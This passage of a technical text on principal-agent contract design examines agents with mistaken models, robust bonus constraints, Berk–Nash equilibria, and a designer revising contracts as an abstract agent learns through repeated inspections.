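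The uncertainties covered do not include errors in the agent's transition model, because the designer's and the agent's returns both come from the same occupancy measure. An agent with such errors expects to visit states at different frequencies than it actually does.

In the inspection example, a wrong belief about the probability has the same effect as misperceiving the bonus. An agent that puts the probability at 0.8 responds to a bonus x as a well-informed agent would respond to 0.75x. The error grows with the bonus, but the margin only allows for an error of fixed size. A large enough bonus still works at 0.8, but an agent that puts the probability at 0.4 responds as if the bonus were −0.25x, so no increase helps.

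The linear program of Yılmaz and colleagues suggests a direct way to handle bounds on P_agent. The designer can include the incentive constraints of every candidate it considers possible, each with its own forecast V_A, instead of drawing one candidate. The constraints remain linear, and under any solution the agent chooses the same action whichever candidate is its model. If the designer knows only that the agent's probability lies between 0.8 and 1, a bonus of 3.33 is enough for every probability in that range and guarantees a net return of 6.

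The bonus needed for this guarantee rises quickly as the bounds widen. If the probability could be as low as 0.7, the bonus has to be 5, and the designer would rather offer nothing. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, no contract based on outcomes works for every agent, because some would inspect only if rewarded for clean parts and others only if rewarded for faulty ones. The designer then has to observe and reward the inspection itself.

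### An agent whose model changes

All these repairs assume that the agent's model stays the same, but an agent that observes the consequences of its actions may revise it. Li and Oikonomou study an agent that faces the same contract in every period. The agent has a finite set of beliefs about what its actions lead to, and all of them may be wrong. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and always takes the action that looks best for the current period.

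If such an agent converges, it will probably converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, the agent's actions are optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are those in its set with the lowest KL divergence from the outcomes those actions produce. The agent can remain wrong about the outcomes of actions it never takes.

Suppose the agent in the inspection example puts the probability at 0.7 because it gives a two-thirds chance to 0.6 and a one-third chance to 0.9. At a bonus of 2.6, skipping every inspection is an equilibrium, since the agent then sees nothing that would change its estimate. Inspecting every part is also an equilibrium, because the results favour 0.9, and at 0.9 a bonus of 2.6 is enough. Which equilibrium the agent reaches depends on where it starts.

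Li and Oikonomou prove that when the agent has two actions, the share of periods in which it takes each one converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium with probability 1. They assume, among other conditions, that no two beliefs fit an action's outcomes equally well. The example violates this condition because its two beliefs fit equally well when the agent skips, but making them differ slightly about uninspected parts can break the tie without removing either equilibrium. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best contract with two actions, given access to exact logarithms. The algorithm picks the equilibrium that is best for the designer, which may not be the one the agent reaches.

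With three actions, the agent may never settle. In Li and Oikonomou's example, each action always leads to its own outcome, and the agent has three beliefs. For any given action, one belief is accurate. A pessimistic belief gives the actual outcome a probability of 25% and otherwise expects an outcome that pays nothing. A confused belief gives the actual outcome only 12.5% and otherwise expects the outcome of another action. Each belief is accurate about one action, pessimistic about another and confused about the remaining one. All three actual outcomes pay 1. (The paper lists a payment of 0 for one of them, apparently by mistake, since the argument needs all three to pay the same.)

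The agent chooses the action whose pessimistic belief is least likely. Each time it takes that action, the probability of the confused belief halves relative to that of the pessimistic one, until the confused belief is the least likely of the three. The confused belief is the pessimistic belief about a different action, so the agent switches to that action and the process repeats.

If the agent starts with equal belief in all three and breaks ties by a fixed order, it takes the first action once, the next one 3 times, the next 7 times, then 15, 31 and 63 times, and so on. Each action's share of all periods keeps moving between about one seventh and four sevenths. The agent earns 1 whatever it does, so it loses nothing, but the designer may care a lot which action it takes. A designer that saw the same action a thousand times in a row could easily conclude that the agent had settled on it.

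Finding an equilibrium is also hard. Li and Oikonomou show that computing even an approximate Berk–Nash equilibrium with n actions takes roughly n^(log n) time, assuming there is no fast way to solve certain problems closely related to Nash equilibria. Under the same assumption, no simple learning rule can be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in polynomial time.

A designer that can revise its contract can solve its problem again whenever the agent's model changes, without waiting for the agent to settle. Revision is essential when the designer profits from the agent's mistakes, as with the payment of 10 for faulty parts. With other contracts, it saves money. For example, a fixed bonus of 5 keeps an agent inspecting as its belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but half that bonus would be enough at 0.9.

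Solving again for the agent's current model isn't enough, because the contract also determines what the agent learns. For the unsure agent, the best contract at the start is no bonus, which leaves the designer with 5, while a bonus of 5 leaves 4.50. Without a bonus the agent never inspects, so its belief never changes and the designer chooses no bonus every time.

Suppose the designer instead offers 5 for the first 20 parts, which costs it about 10 in total compared with offering nothing. If 18 of these parts are clean, the agent goes from favouring 0.6 at odds of 2 to 1 to favouring 0.9 at about 46 to 1. A bonus of 2.54 is now enough, and the designer nets 6.71 per part. It recovers its investment within six more parts. This assumes that the agent looks only at the current part. An agent that foresaw the cut might refuse to inspect to keep its bonus high.

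The agent's learning also undermines the designer's inferences about it. Yılmaz and colleagues update their posterior as if every observation were evidence about the same model. But no fixed candidate model is consistent with an agent that refuses an offer of 2.6 on the first day and accepts it a month later. The designer would have to replace each candidate model with a starting belief and a rule for updating it, then predict how that belief would change under each contract the designer might offer.
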